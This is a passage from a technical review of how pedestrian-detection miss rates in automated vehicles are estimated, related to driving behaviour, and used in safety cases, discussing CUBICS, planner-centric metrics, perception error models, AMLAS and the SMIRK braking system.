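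In the most extreme case, the test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple calculation gives a recall of 0%, while CUBICS gives an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. The CUBICS result is better because it shows how little evidence there is, but the 0.33 comes mostly from the base rate. With the flat prior, the 95% interval runs from 1% to 84%.

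### Wrong priors and wrong weather labels

To test how sensitive the estimates are to the prior, Herd and colleagues changed the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9. Expected recall on clear days hardly changed, rising from 0.6499 to 0.6503. In fog, it rose from 0.217 to 0.283. They describe this as a shift of roughly 3%, which is the change in each direction from the middle value (3.3 percentage points). The full change is 6.7 percentage points.

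This is a mild test, since the prior in CUBICS has the weight of only two people. If a team instead started from 100 clear-day pedestrians, 65 of whom the detector found, and added the 22 people in fog, expected recall in fog would be 0.57. The team could easily make this mistake by taking the clear-day result as its best guess for an untested condition.

In a second test, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into two other situations, as if someone had mislabelled the weather. The estimate rose moderately for snow at night, which had plenty of its own data, while even small amounts of wrong evidence visibly changed the estimate for fog at dawn.

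In the published counts, one per cent of the clear-day evidence is 42 people, about 27 of whom the detector found. If these people are mislabelled as fog, expected recall in fog doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. Herd and colleagues conclude that such errors mainly make the situations look more alike, without creating false precision, and report that the uncertainty grows as more evidence is mislabelled. By their formula, however, additional evidence can only reduce the uncertainty of the category that receives it, and in this example the uncertainty for fog falls from 0.083 to 0.030.

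A team should check every weather label in its rare situations by hand, which is feasible for 22 people. Checking is harder in shadow mode, because the car has to judge the weather itself. Someone or something also has to notice the people the detector missed.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Misses may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night. The method counts a distant, hidden pedestrian the same as a nearby one in plain view. It also gives old and new evidence the same weight, so the stated confidence can remain high after the network's performance has changed.

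### Reweighting for the roads the car will use

CUBICS also combines the results for each situation into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For people, this estimate is 0.6532, the same as the pooled recall. The match is not evidence that the method works, because Herd and colleagues took the frequencies from the test set itself. Weighting each situation's recall by its share of the test set always gives the pooled recall.

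The combined estimate is about 21 times as uncertain as the pooled one. Herd and colleagues attribute this to situations with little data and to doubt about how often each situation occurs, both of which pooling hides. But an ordinary statistical calculation gives no such increase when the recall values and frequencies come from the same sample. The factor of 21 depends on how subjective logic combines estimates. It is a useful reminder that the pooled estimate understates the uncertainty, but a team should not treat the factor as a measured margin of error.

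Reweighting becomes informative when the frequencies come from the car's operational profile instead of the test set. Suppose that 70% of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen on clear days, 25% on rainy nights and 5% in fog at dawn or dusk. The expected recall is then

0.70 × 0.650 + 0.25 × 0.581 + 0.05 × 0.250 = 0.613

The miss rate rises from about 35% in the test set to 39% in this invented profile. If fog made up 10% of encounters and clear days 65%, it would be about 41%. The weights have to be shares of encounters rather than driving time, because a car may drive for hours in fog and meet hardly anybody.

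The uncertainty about fog almost disappears in this average. If recall in fog ranges from 0.10 to 0.44, overall recall ranges only from 0.605 to 0.622. That may be precise enough to estimate total risk, but it doesn't help the people the car meets in fog. A report should therefore give the miss rate and its upper limit for each situation next to the reweighted figure.

Reweighting also assumes that recall within each situation is the same on the road as in the test. If clear days in the test set mostly show wide American streets and the car will drive in narrow European ones, changing the weights does not correct the result.

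### Whether a failure probability can be measured

Safety researchers disagree about how much they can learn from this kind of calculation. The engineers who proposed the 95% criterion for the pedestrian detector's safety contract argue that directly measuring the probability of failure is feasible only for trivial examples. A team can test only a limited number of images, and a network may respond very differently to two similar ones. They therefore want to use test results as one kind of evidence among several.

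The second reason is weaker than it may seem, because if the test encounters are a random sample of those the car will have, the measured miss rate is a valid estimate however erratic the network is. Erratic behaviour becomes a problem when the sample is not random, because the team then has to infer from the images it tested how the network will handle others. Most test sets are not random samples, since teams put them together from available recordings and fill quotas for rare situations.

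Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, are more optimistic. They want to estimate the remaining error of a network that looks for obstacles in front of freight trains without staff on board. In their first method, they test n independent images and add a margin to the measured error rate p:

margin = 1 / (2n) + z × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

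For 99.9% confidence (z = 3.09), measuring an error rate of 4% with a margin of 0.1 percentage points requires 367,702 images. A margin of one percentage point requires only about 3,800.

Peleska and colleagues call the independence of the images "the crucial problem" with this method. Obstacles that look different to a person may be much the same to the network, so a large and apparently varied test set may exercise only part of the network. Their second method therefore analyses the network's internal calculations and sorts images into equivalence classes, which are groups of images for which the network reaches the same result in the same way. The tester checks that the test images cover every known class and estimates the probability that an image belongs to an undiscovered class. As a precaution, the calculation counts every image in an undiscovered class as a missed obstacle.

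Peleska and colleagues illustrate the second method with invented numbers. Ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, give 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacle, making 165 in total. If the network misses an obstacle in 2% of images, spread evenly over these classes, the probability that an image falls into any given class is 0.00012. Covering all the classes, including those for false alarms, takes about 53,000 images on average, so they use batches of 90,000. With five batches, or 450,000 images, the upper limit on the rate of missed obstacles is about 2.1%.

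The second method gives a better idea of what the test has covered, but it still needs independent images from the conditions in which the train will run. Without them, a class may seem rare just because the team rarely photographed the obstacles in it. Peleska and colleagues expect that teams will have to create many of the test images by altering existing ones, but altered versions of one photograph are no more independent than frames of the same encounter.

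The method had not yet been applied to real obstacles. Classes were calculated only for a network that recognises handwritten digits, and no public dataset of railway obstacles was available for the sample-size example. Using the method for a city car would also require a different definition of failure. An unstaffed train should stop for any obstacle, so an image in which the network finds a car but misses the person in front of it does not count as dangerous. On a city street, where almost every image contains a car, that rule would leave most missed pedestrians uncounted.

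### The independence of redundant channels

Peleska and colleagues combine several detection channels, so no single network needs a very low error rate. With three modules of two channels each, they calculate fewer than one hazardous failure in 10 million hours for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, even if each network has an error rate of about 4%. This calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. They consider it unnecessary to test for an error rate of one in a trillion, which would take about 10 trillion images, since current training methods cannot guarantee even 1%.

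*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examines how far redundancy reduces the testing needed when the networks' errors are slightly correlated. Depending on the assumptions, testing two networks still takes between 37 billion and about 500 trillion frames, and testing three takes between 5 billion and 94 trillion. According to the paper, correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature, and a team would need tests to show that its networks' errors were so weakly correlated.

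The reason is that correlation matters more as the networks improve. For two channels with the same miss rate p and a correlation of ρ between their misses, the probability that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each channel misses 4% of pedestrians, a correlation of 0.01 between their misses raises the joint miss rate from 0.16% to 0.20%. If each misses one in 10,000, the same correlation raises the joint rate from one in 100 million to about one in a million. In the earlier example of the camera and second channel in fog, the correlation was only about 0.14, yet joint misses were five times as frequent as the target allowed.

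The two sides of the dispute are partly discussing different quantities. A team can measure a 5% limit on one camera network's failure rate if it has a few hundred independent encounters in each important situation, correct labels and a network that doesn't change. Peleska and colleagues also need independent channels to show that a train using such a network is safe. The sceptics are right that a team cannot measure failure rates as low as one in a million, or failure rates in conditions it cannot sample. However, they have to assume that their other evidence is informative about the untested images, which is difficult to check with numbers.

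In the running example, the team could test the two channels together instead of assuming they are independent. If it runs the camera and the second channel on the same 3,000 independent encounters, and at least one channel finds the pedestrian every time, it can claim with 95% confidence that both miss the pedestrian in at most 0.1% of encounters. The encounters have to follow the operational profile, so about 60 of them (2%) would be in fog. Those 60 alone would support a limit of only about 5% on the joint miss rate in fog.

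## Whether model scores predict how the vehicle drives

A miss rate measures only the detector, but whether the vehicle collides also depends on every system between the detector and the brakes. The tracking software may compensate for a detection missed in one frame, or the planner may mishandle a pedestrian whom the detector found. A team that sets a target for the miss rate therefore needs to know how well that rate predicts the way the vehicle drives.

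### From a missed frame to the brakes

Suppose the camera network misses a pedestrian in one frame. If the tracking software already has a track for her, it usually estimates her new position from her earlier movement and keeps her on the object list. If she has only just appeared, she has no track, but the fusion software can still add her if the lidar has detected her and the software accepts objects from a single sensor. If it requires detections from two sensors, the camera's miss means that the lidar's detection is discarded too. The planner then receives a list without her, and the car keeps its speed. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, each further frame brings the car 1.4 metres closer to her.

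The same number of missed detections can do more or less harm depending on when they occur. In this invented example, which leaves out the lidar, a pedestrian steps into the lane 28 metres ahead of a car driving at 50 km/h. Without braking, the car would reach her in two seconds, or 20 frames. The tracker reports a new person to the planner after four consecutive detections and drops her after five consecutive misses. The brakes take hold 0.3 seconds after the report and slow the car at 7 m/s².

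| | Scattered misses | Consecutive misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frames | 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18 | 1 to 10 |
| Recall over the 20 frames | 50% | 50% |
| Tracker reports her | Frame 4, 22 m away | Frame 14, 8 m away |
| Brakes take hold | 18 m away | 4 m away |
| Outcome | Car stops 4 m short | Car hits her at about 42 km/h |

If the tracker reported people after a single detection, the impact speed in the second case would drop to about 31 km/h, but every one-frame false alarm would reach the planner too.

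Errors in a pedestrian's position can also affect driving, even when the detector finds the pedestrian. Some tracking software calculates speed from the last two positions. At ten frames per second, a box that jumps sideways by 20 centimetres makes a standing person appear to move at 2 m/s. The jump may barely change the intersection over union (IoU), but the car may brake unnecessarily or wrongly predict that the person will leave the lane.

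### Comparing plans instead of boxes

The criticality weights described earlier use distances and speeds to estimate how much an error matters. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, use a planner instead. They run it once on the ground truth and once on the detector's output, and measure how much the two plans differ.

Their planner is a neural network trained on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. It divides the surroundings into squares of 30 by 30 centimetres and estimates how likely the car is to be in each square at each quarter-second over the next four seconds. The metric, *planning KL-divergence* (PKL), is

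PKL = Σ_Δ D(P_Δ ‖ Q_Δ)

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P_Δ is the plan for Δ seconds ahead based on the ground truth, Q_Δ is the plan for the same moment based on the detections, and x runs over the squares. A perfect detector has a PKL of 0.

For example, a simplified planner might have only two options, to stop or to continue. With a child in the lane, it gives stopping a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses the child, this falls to 0.1, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.76. If the detector instead misses a distant parked car and the probability of stopping only drops from 0.9 to 0.88, the divergence is 0.002. The missed child therefore counts for much more than the missed car, without anyone having to choose a weight for either.

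However, the formula measures how much the plan changes, regardless of the harm that results. If the road is clear but a false detection of a child raises the probability of stopping from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is again 1.76, so needless braking gets the same score as driving into a child.

Philion and colleagues tested whether PKL matches human judgement by showing people two sets of detection errors in the same scene and asking which was more dangerous. They chose scenes in which PKL disagreed with the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. People agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses across 75 scenes. This is only moderate evidence, because the researchers were not sure that all respondents understood the task, and a survey can't establish which errors lead to crashes.

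PKL also gives little weight to errors that do not affect the current plan. One detector got its best score in a scene where it falsely detected several pedestrians while the car was waiting at a traffic light. Missing a real pedestrian beside a waiting car might affect the score just as little, although she could step in front of the car a moment later. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that detecting people on the pavement is crucial for a robotaxi, and they recommend PKL as an additional metric rather than a replacement.

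The score depends on the planner as well as the detector. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another metric of this kind, warns that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and that a team must verify the planner before using it to judge perception. If the planner has learned to ignore people at the kerb, failing to detect them will not affect the detector's score.

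### Driving with a model of the detector's mistakes

PKL compares plans without carrying them out. With a *perception error model*, a team can put a detector's typical mistakes into a driving simulator and see whether the car crashes. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built such models for Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu:

1. They replayed recordings from nuScenes through Apollo's perception software and saved the objects it reported.
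2. They matched these objects to the labelled ones, allowing a distance of up to 10 metres.
3. They divided the space around the car into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, with four levels of visibility for each.
4. For each combination, they estimated how often a detected object is missed at the next step, how often a missed one is found again, and how far the reported positions are off.
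5. In the simulator, they removed or shifted the true objects at random according to these estimates, and passed the result to Apollo's planner.

The fourth step distinguishes scattered misses from consecutive ones. Suppose two detectors both find a person in 90% of frames. After a miss, the first has a 90% chance of finding her in the next frame and the second has a 10% chance. The chance that a run of misses lasts at least ten frames is one in a billion for the first detector and 39% for the second.

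Piazzoni and colleagues compared three sensor setups: camera only, lidar only, and camera, lidar and radar together. They simulated each one 500 times in three scenarios and counted the runs in which the car came within a metre of a pedestrian or another vehicle. This never happened with the lidar-only or combined setups. With the camera alone, it happened in 99.2% of runs with a jaywalking pedestrian, 61.6% of runs behind a slow vehicle, and 59.0% of runs with both. The third scenario was safer than the first because the car drove more slowly behind the other vehicle.

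In the jaywalking scenario, the camera-only setup detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, but it failed because the positions it reported were too inaccurate for the planner to predict the collision. This is good evidence that a detection rate can hide a dangerous fault, though the matching rule contributed, since its 10-metre limit counts a box 8 metres from the pedestrian as a detection. A 2-metre limit might have revealed the problem without any simulation.

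The simulation can only show the effects of errors that the model includes. Piazzoni and colleagues left out false alarms, so their simulated cars never brake for an object that isn't there, and they did not model the weather. The nuScenes labels are also half a second apart, so the fitted model has little information about shorter gaps. A team would need physical tests to confirm that the simulated car behaves like a real one. Even so, the method takes much less computation than rendering camera images, and a team can use it to find out which errors its planner tolerates before setting a target for the detector.

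### Sixteen detectors in the same simulated car

A more direct approach is to put several detectors into the same car in turn and check whether it drives better with the better-scoring ones. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) did this in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, using the CARLA simulator and 16 lidar detectors (eight designs, each saved after 36 and 72 hours of training). With each detector, the car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic, using the same tracker and planner throughout.

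The table shows how strongly four offline scores were correlated with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which is the share of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. A coefficient of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. (The signs are left out.)

| Offline score | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
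| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Distance between the ends of the two plans | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Ordinary detection scores correlated well with driving performance, and better than the two planner-based scores did. This undermines the assumption that a score is necessarily more relevant because it involves a planner, but it does not refute PKL, which Schreier and colleagues did not test. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score.

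These coefficients are probably higher than a development team would find, because the 16 detectors included half-trained ones and a wide range of quality makes a correlation stronger. Choosing between two good detectors is harder. Schreier and colleagues also computed the detection scores from the simulated drives themselves, so the study does not show whether a score on a separate test set would predict driving equally well. With only 16 detectors, the 95% interval around 0.81 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.93, so the ranking of the top two scores could easily be due to chance.

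Detection scores are still useful for discarding weak candidates. They took about four minutes to compute, while driving all the routes with one detector took three days.

### One network from sensors to path

A single network that turns sensor data directly into a driving path may have no pedestrian detector to score. Some of these networks also produce other outputs, such as UniAD, which tracks objects, maps lanes and predicts where other road users will go. A team can test these outputs with the usual indicators, but the path may not depend on them, so the network could detect a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that hits her. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of good driving than it would be for a separate detector.

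A team can check whether the network uses what it detects by rendering the same scene with and without a pedestrian in the lane. If the vehicle's path is the same in both versions, the network is not using its detection of the pedestrian. If the path changes, the team still has to check that the new path is safe.

The main indicators then have to describe the path. Older ones measure how far it is from the path a human driver took. This can penalise a safe alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side, and treat a dangerous deviation as a small error. NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded drives, instead checks each planned path of four seconds against a set of rules. Its original score is

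PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC is 0 if the car would cause a collision, and DAC is 0 if it would leave the drivable area. Either failure reduces the score to zero. TTC stands for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. A path that is safe and comfortable but makes only 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 12, or 0.92.

For the hazard in the running example, the closest replacement for the detector's miss rate would be the share of encounters in which the planned path fails to avoid the pedestrian. A team would have to report this share separately, because an average over all scenes includes many without a pedestrian. The recording also limits the test, because the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

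### Path errors and driving, from 2018 to 2026

Several studies have tested whether such offline scores predict how direct networks drive in a simulator. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tests 45 networks trained to steer from camera images. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeats the comparison with 82 networks on harder routes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems tested both on NAVSIM and in CARLA. The table again leaves out the signs.

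| Study | Networks | Offline score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | 45 | Squared steering error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| | | The same, with two side cameras added | 0.77 |
| Aich and colleagues | 82 | Share of wrong steering directions (left, straight, right) | 0.22 |
| | | Share of large relative steering errors | 0.56 |
| | | Errors weighted by uncertainty | 0.69 |
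| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Distance from the human path | 0.14 |
| | 8 | PDM score | 0.90 |
| | 8 | Progress alone | 0.83 |
| | 8 | Absence of collisions alone | 0.45 |

The 2018 study measured driving by the share of trips completed, while the other two used the driving score. The 2018 figures also cover only the half of the networks with the lowest offline error, so the rows are not directly comparable.

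Codevilla and colleagues describe two networks with similar average steering errors. One completed most trips, while the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The average error did not reveal these few brief mistakes, much as recall did not reveal the ten consecutive misses in the timeline.

Adding side cameras helped because their images resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off course. A recording of good driving contains few such views, but a car that makes small errors will soon encounter them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this mismatch among four reasons why open-loop results and driving results disagree. The others are that offline scores often penalise valid alternatives, that recorded road users do not react to the car, and that a recording leaves out the car's controller and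 the simulator's peculiarities.

Aich and colleagues propose a score that gives more weight to errors in frames where the network's output is uncertain. They measure this uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and checking how much the output varies. The score combines several kinds of error, with weights the paper calls "optimized". If they tuned the weights on the same 82 networks, 0.69 is probably too high. Many of the 82 are also versions of one another, so there are fewer than 82 independent cases. In tests with small vehicles, the weighted error did best in staged scenes, but on a longer outdoor route the plain error was more strongly correlated with the driving score.

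The coefficient of 0.90 for the PDM score looks impressive, but it comes from eight systems. By the usual approximation, the true value could be as low as 0.5, and the one for collisions could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.9. It would be premature to conclude that progress predicts good driving better than the absence of collisions does. (For the distance from the human path, Wang and colleagues print 0.36, but their table gives 0.14. With seven systems, neither differs clearly from zero.)

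SafeDrive had the best collision result but came third on the PDM score and fifth in the driving test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also state that the version of the test used for these figures reports slow driving separately.

The driving score is a poor measure of safety. Hitting a pedestrian halves it, so a car that hits one and finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without harming anyone. A team making a safety argument would want to know how well model scores correlate with pedestrian collisions, which none of these coefficients measures.

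Newer benchmarks may narrow the gap. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) replaces one long open-loop test with two four-second stages, and reports a strong correlation with eight-second simulated drives, particularly for learned planners. But *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still advises treating open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, because they cannot measure how errors build up or whether the car recovers from them. That seems right for now, so a team can use such scores to choose which networks to test in a simulator, but not as a substitute for those tests.

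### Standing water and school buses

Good detection may not be enough on real roads either. In 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that could slow down for standing water and still drive into it. Slowing down suggests that the driving system had detected something ahead, but several faults could explain why it kept going. For example, the system might have misjudged the depth, or its planner might have treated the water as passable at low speed. A test that only checked whether the system had detected the water could have counted both cases as successes.

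A team can look for such faults by recording, in each encounter, whether the system detected the hazard, how it classified it, what path it planned, and where the car stopped. If the car detects the water in 99% of encounters but stops before reaching it in only 90% of the encounters where it detects it, it drives into the water in about 11% of all encounters. Halving the detector's miss rate would reduce that figure by less than half a percentage point.

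A repair also needs its own test. Federal regulators have asked whether Waymo's fix for its cars' behaviour around school buses worked. Suppose a car handles a stopped school bus wrongly in one in every 200 encounters, and the developers change the software. If the change has no effect, the car still has a 61% chance of getting through the next 100 encounters without an error. The developers need about 600 independent encounters without an error to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate has fallen.

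Replaying the original incidents is a sensible start, but developers may have tuned the repair to those cases. The new test should therefore also include buses at other angles, in other light and partly hidden by traffic. It should include buses that are not picking anybody up, because stopping for every parked bus would be a new fault. The team also has to rerun its earlier pedestrian tests on the new software, even if the detector has not changed.

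## Using test results in a safety case

A miss rate alone does not show that a car is acceptably safe. The team also has to state which claim the rate supports, under what conditions, and why the test is trustworthy.

### One branch of the argument

Safety engineers often draw a safety case in *goal structuring notation* (GSN), a standard set of labelled boxes and arrows. A *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a *solution*, at the bottom of the diagram, refers to evidence. Other boxes hold the context in which a claim applies, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a strategy. The table shows a small branch of a safety case for the pedestrian detector, with invented numbers.

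| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The camera network fails to find at most 5% of pedestrians in time for the car to stop |
| Context | City streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in any weather except snow |
| Assumption | The lens is clean |
| Strategy | Argue separately for clear days, clear nights and fog |
| Justification | A single miss rate can hide failures in fog |
| Goal 2 (under the strategy) | In fog, the network fails to find at most 5% of pedestrians in time |
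| Solution (under goal 2) | Report on 124 independent encounters in fog, with two misses |

The solution is just strong enough for goal 2, since two misses in 124 encounters support a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. Clear days and nights would each need their own goal and test report. Even then, a reviewer should reject the branch, because the context includes rain and the strategy omits it.

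A diagram can also mark where such doubts arise. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes *assurance claim points*, marks on the diagram that link to a separate argument about confidence. They can apply to the context, a solution or an inference. In this branch, the missing rain makes an inference faulty. If the 124 encounters came from only three foggy mornings, the solution would be weak. At each point, the team gives its reasons for believing the step, lists the remaining doubts and argues that they are small enough to accept.

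### Four kinds of evidence

The engineers who proposed the 95% criterion for the detector's safety contract sort evidence into four kinds:

- *Residual failure rates* measure performance directly, for example as a miss rate.
- *Evaluations of insufficiencies* look for known weaknesses of trained networks, such as sensitivity to noise or unreliable confidence values.
- *Evidence on design-time controls* shows that measures taken during development worked, for example that extra training images of cyclists reduced the misses among cyclists.
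- *Evidence on operation-time controls* does the same for measures that act while the car is driving, such as a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images.

Failure rates are the most direct kind of evidence, but they are not enough on their own, because a team can test only a small sample of the images the car will meet. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) describes the further conditions that must hold. The test set must be able to reveal the faults that matter and must represent the conditions of use. Reaching the target in the test must correspond to meeting the requirement on the road. The result must also hold for untested inputs, even where nobody knows what might cause a failure.

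An experiment with a network trained on the CityPersons street images shows how a test set can fall short. Researchers searched the network's internal layers for feature maps, which are groups of neurons that respond to a particular pattern, and found ten that responded to people's lower bodies. These maps were active in 80% to 85% of cases when the lower body was visible, but in only 5% to 25% when it was masked. If nearly everybody in a test set has visible legs, a good score could conceal a weakness in detecting people behind parked cars.

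The experiment compared activations rather than miss rates, so it does not show that the network misses such people, but it does give the team a reason to test the network on them separately. The second kind of evidence usually helps in this way, by showing where a failure rate may be misleading.

### Setting and verifying requirements with AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case about a trained component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a GSN pattern with blanks that the team fills in for its own system.

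In the second stage, the team turns the component's safety requirements into requirements that it can test on a network. AMLAS calls for at least two types, performance requirements and robustness requirements. Performance requirements set limits on measurements such as the miss rate. Robustness requirements list conditions, such as the amount of rain or how much of a sign is hidden, and give the range of each over which performance must hold.

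The team then has to show that a network meeting these requirements would make the vehicle safe enough. Paterson and colleagues suggest expert review, or a simulation in which the component meets its requirements exactly. Before training the pedestrian detector, the team could simulate one that misses 5% of pedestrians and count the collisions. If the car hits too many people, the requirement is too weak.

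Verification, the fifth stage, has to be independent of development. Paterson and colleagues want testers to choose the data with an "adversarial mindset", so that difficult but realistic cases occur more often than on the road. The resulting miss rate therefore needs reweighting before it can be applied to ordinary driving.

Testers can supplement test results with mathematical proofs that small changes to particular images will not alter the network's output. These proofs take too much computation for many of the networks used in industry. They may also cover changes that mean little on a road, since a limit on how much each pixel can vary does not correspond to a density of fog.

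Choosing the numbers is still difficult with AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues use the stop-sign detector already described, including the doubtful step of merging three requirements into one average precision. They also list how to define precise metrics as an open question.

### SMIRK's requirements and test sets

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system whose developers published the code, the data and the safety case for its trained component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built it with AMLAS to give other researchers a complete example. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

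When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, SMIRK passes the camera image to a YOLOv5 detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether the contents of the detector's bounding box resemble the training images. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes both checks and a few plausibility rules.

In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues identified two dangers. The system could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe, but ghost braking as much harder for the driver to counteract.

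The simulator offered eight human figures and five simple shapes. The developers trained the network on two men and a woman, with cylinders as examples of objects to ignore. They used another man and woman, with spheres and cones, for internal tests. Engineers from a different company then ran the final verification on 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. No figure appears in more than one set, which prevents the most obvious form of data leakage.

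| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last two columns give the results of the final verification. SMIRK also comfortably met its requirements for position (within 50 cm) and speed (ten images per second). The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image in the system tests took about 52 milliseconds to process.

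The first two rows slightly understate both figures because Borg and colleagues divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Among images with a pedestrian, the complete system found 98.0% within 80 metres and missed 3.4% within 50 metres.

### What SMIRK missed

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives in both the internal test and the verification. Adding the anomaly detector brought the rate well below the limit. The remaining false positives were mostly distant children whose boxes fitted badly, and Borg and colleagues argue that braking for a child is correct even then. That is reasonable, since the requirement exists to prevent ghost braking.

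The rate per image also depends heavily on what the images show. Subtraction shows that the detector produced 456 false positives in the 1,000 images of cubes and pyramids. The overall rate looks low because these images make up less than 0.5% of the verification set. The same network would produce more false positives on a road with more unfamiliar objects.

The fourth requirement is less clear. Borg and colleagues state that at most 1% of the five-frame runs may have more than one miss, but their results tables apply a limit of 3%. The complete system's rate of 2.3% is within the limit in the tables but exceeds the one in the text. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement.

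The anomaly detector caused most of these misses. Within 50 metres, it raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 165 to 2,927. About 92% of the additional images showed the construction worker, whose clothes probably looked unlike anything in the training data. He appears in roughly a third of the close images that show a pedestrian, so the complete system missed him in about 9% of the close images showing him. This exceeds the 7% limit, although the average for all three pedestrians is well below it.

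SMIRK has a separate requirement to identify people whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues reported results for male pedestrians, all of whom are the construction worker in this test set. However, they checked the numerical limits separately only for children, whom they considered the most difficult group. The miss rate for children within 50 metres was 0.8%. In operation, once the system rejects an object as an anomaly, it continues to treat it as one, so a wrong rejection in a single frame could stop it from braking for the worker at all.

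The system tests did not reveal this weakness. Borg and colleagues used pairwise coverage to reduce 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios with pedestrians, four of which include the construction worker. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 and 20 metres away. SMIRK slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before one impact, but only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before the other. Full braking over most of 20 metres should reduce the speed by several metres per second, and the paper does not explain the second result.

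### How far the simulated results carry

The verification set is large, but it shows only three people. More images of these people can improve the estimate for them, but provide little information about anybody else. If one unfamiliar outfit could raise the miss rate this much, a city with thousands of different outfits might contain many more such cases.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that little else varies in the images. Apart from moving clouds, nothing appears in a scene unless a script puts it there. The network therefore never had to tell a pedestrian from a tree trunk or a roadside sign. All the pedestrians also have the same radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests. In earlier work, some of the same researchers ran very similar driving tests in two simulators and got considerably different results.

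Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but think the work on data and deployment would have to change the most. This seems right, so SMIRK's miss rates support claims only about the simulator. The SMIRK safety case is more useful as a template, partly because they published enough detail for others to find its weak points.

### How much a metric contributes

The SMIRK figures are precise, but a reviewer may doubt whether they apply to the claim. Subjective logic, which CUBICS uses to estimate recall in rare situations, can also express this kind of doubt. The team gives the test a trust value t between 0 and 1 and uses it to discount the result:

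discounted belief = t × belief

discounted uncertainty = 1 − t × (belief + disbelief)

Disbelief is calculated in the same way as belief, but from the number of missed pedestrians. It is s / (r + s + 2), where r is the number of pedestrians found and s the number missed. The expected recall is again the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. Suppose the detector finds 392 of 400 pedestrians, the base rate is 0.5, and the claim is that the detector misses at most 5% of pedestrians.

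| Test result | Trust | Belief | Uncertainty | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 392 of 400 found | 1.00 | 0.975 | 0.005 | 2.2% |
| 392 of 400 found | 0.80 | 0.780 | 0.204 | 11.8% |
| 3,920 of 4,000 found | 0.80 | 0.784 | 0.200 | 11.6% |
| 392 of 400 found | 0.95 | 0.926 | 0.055 | 4.6% |

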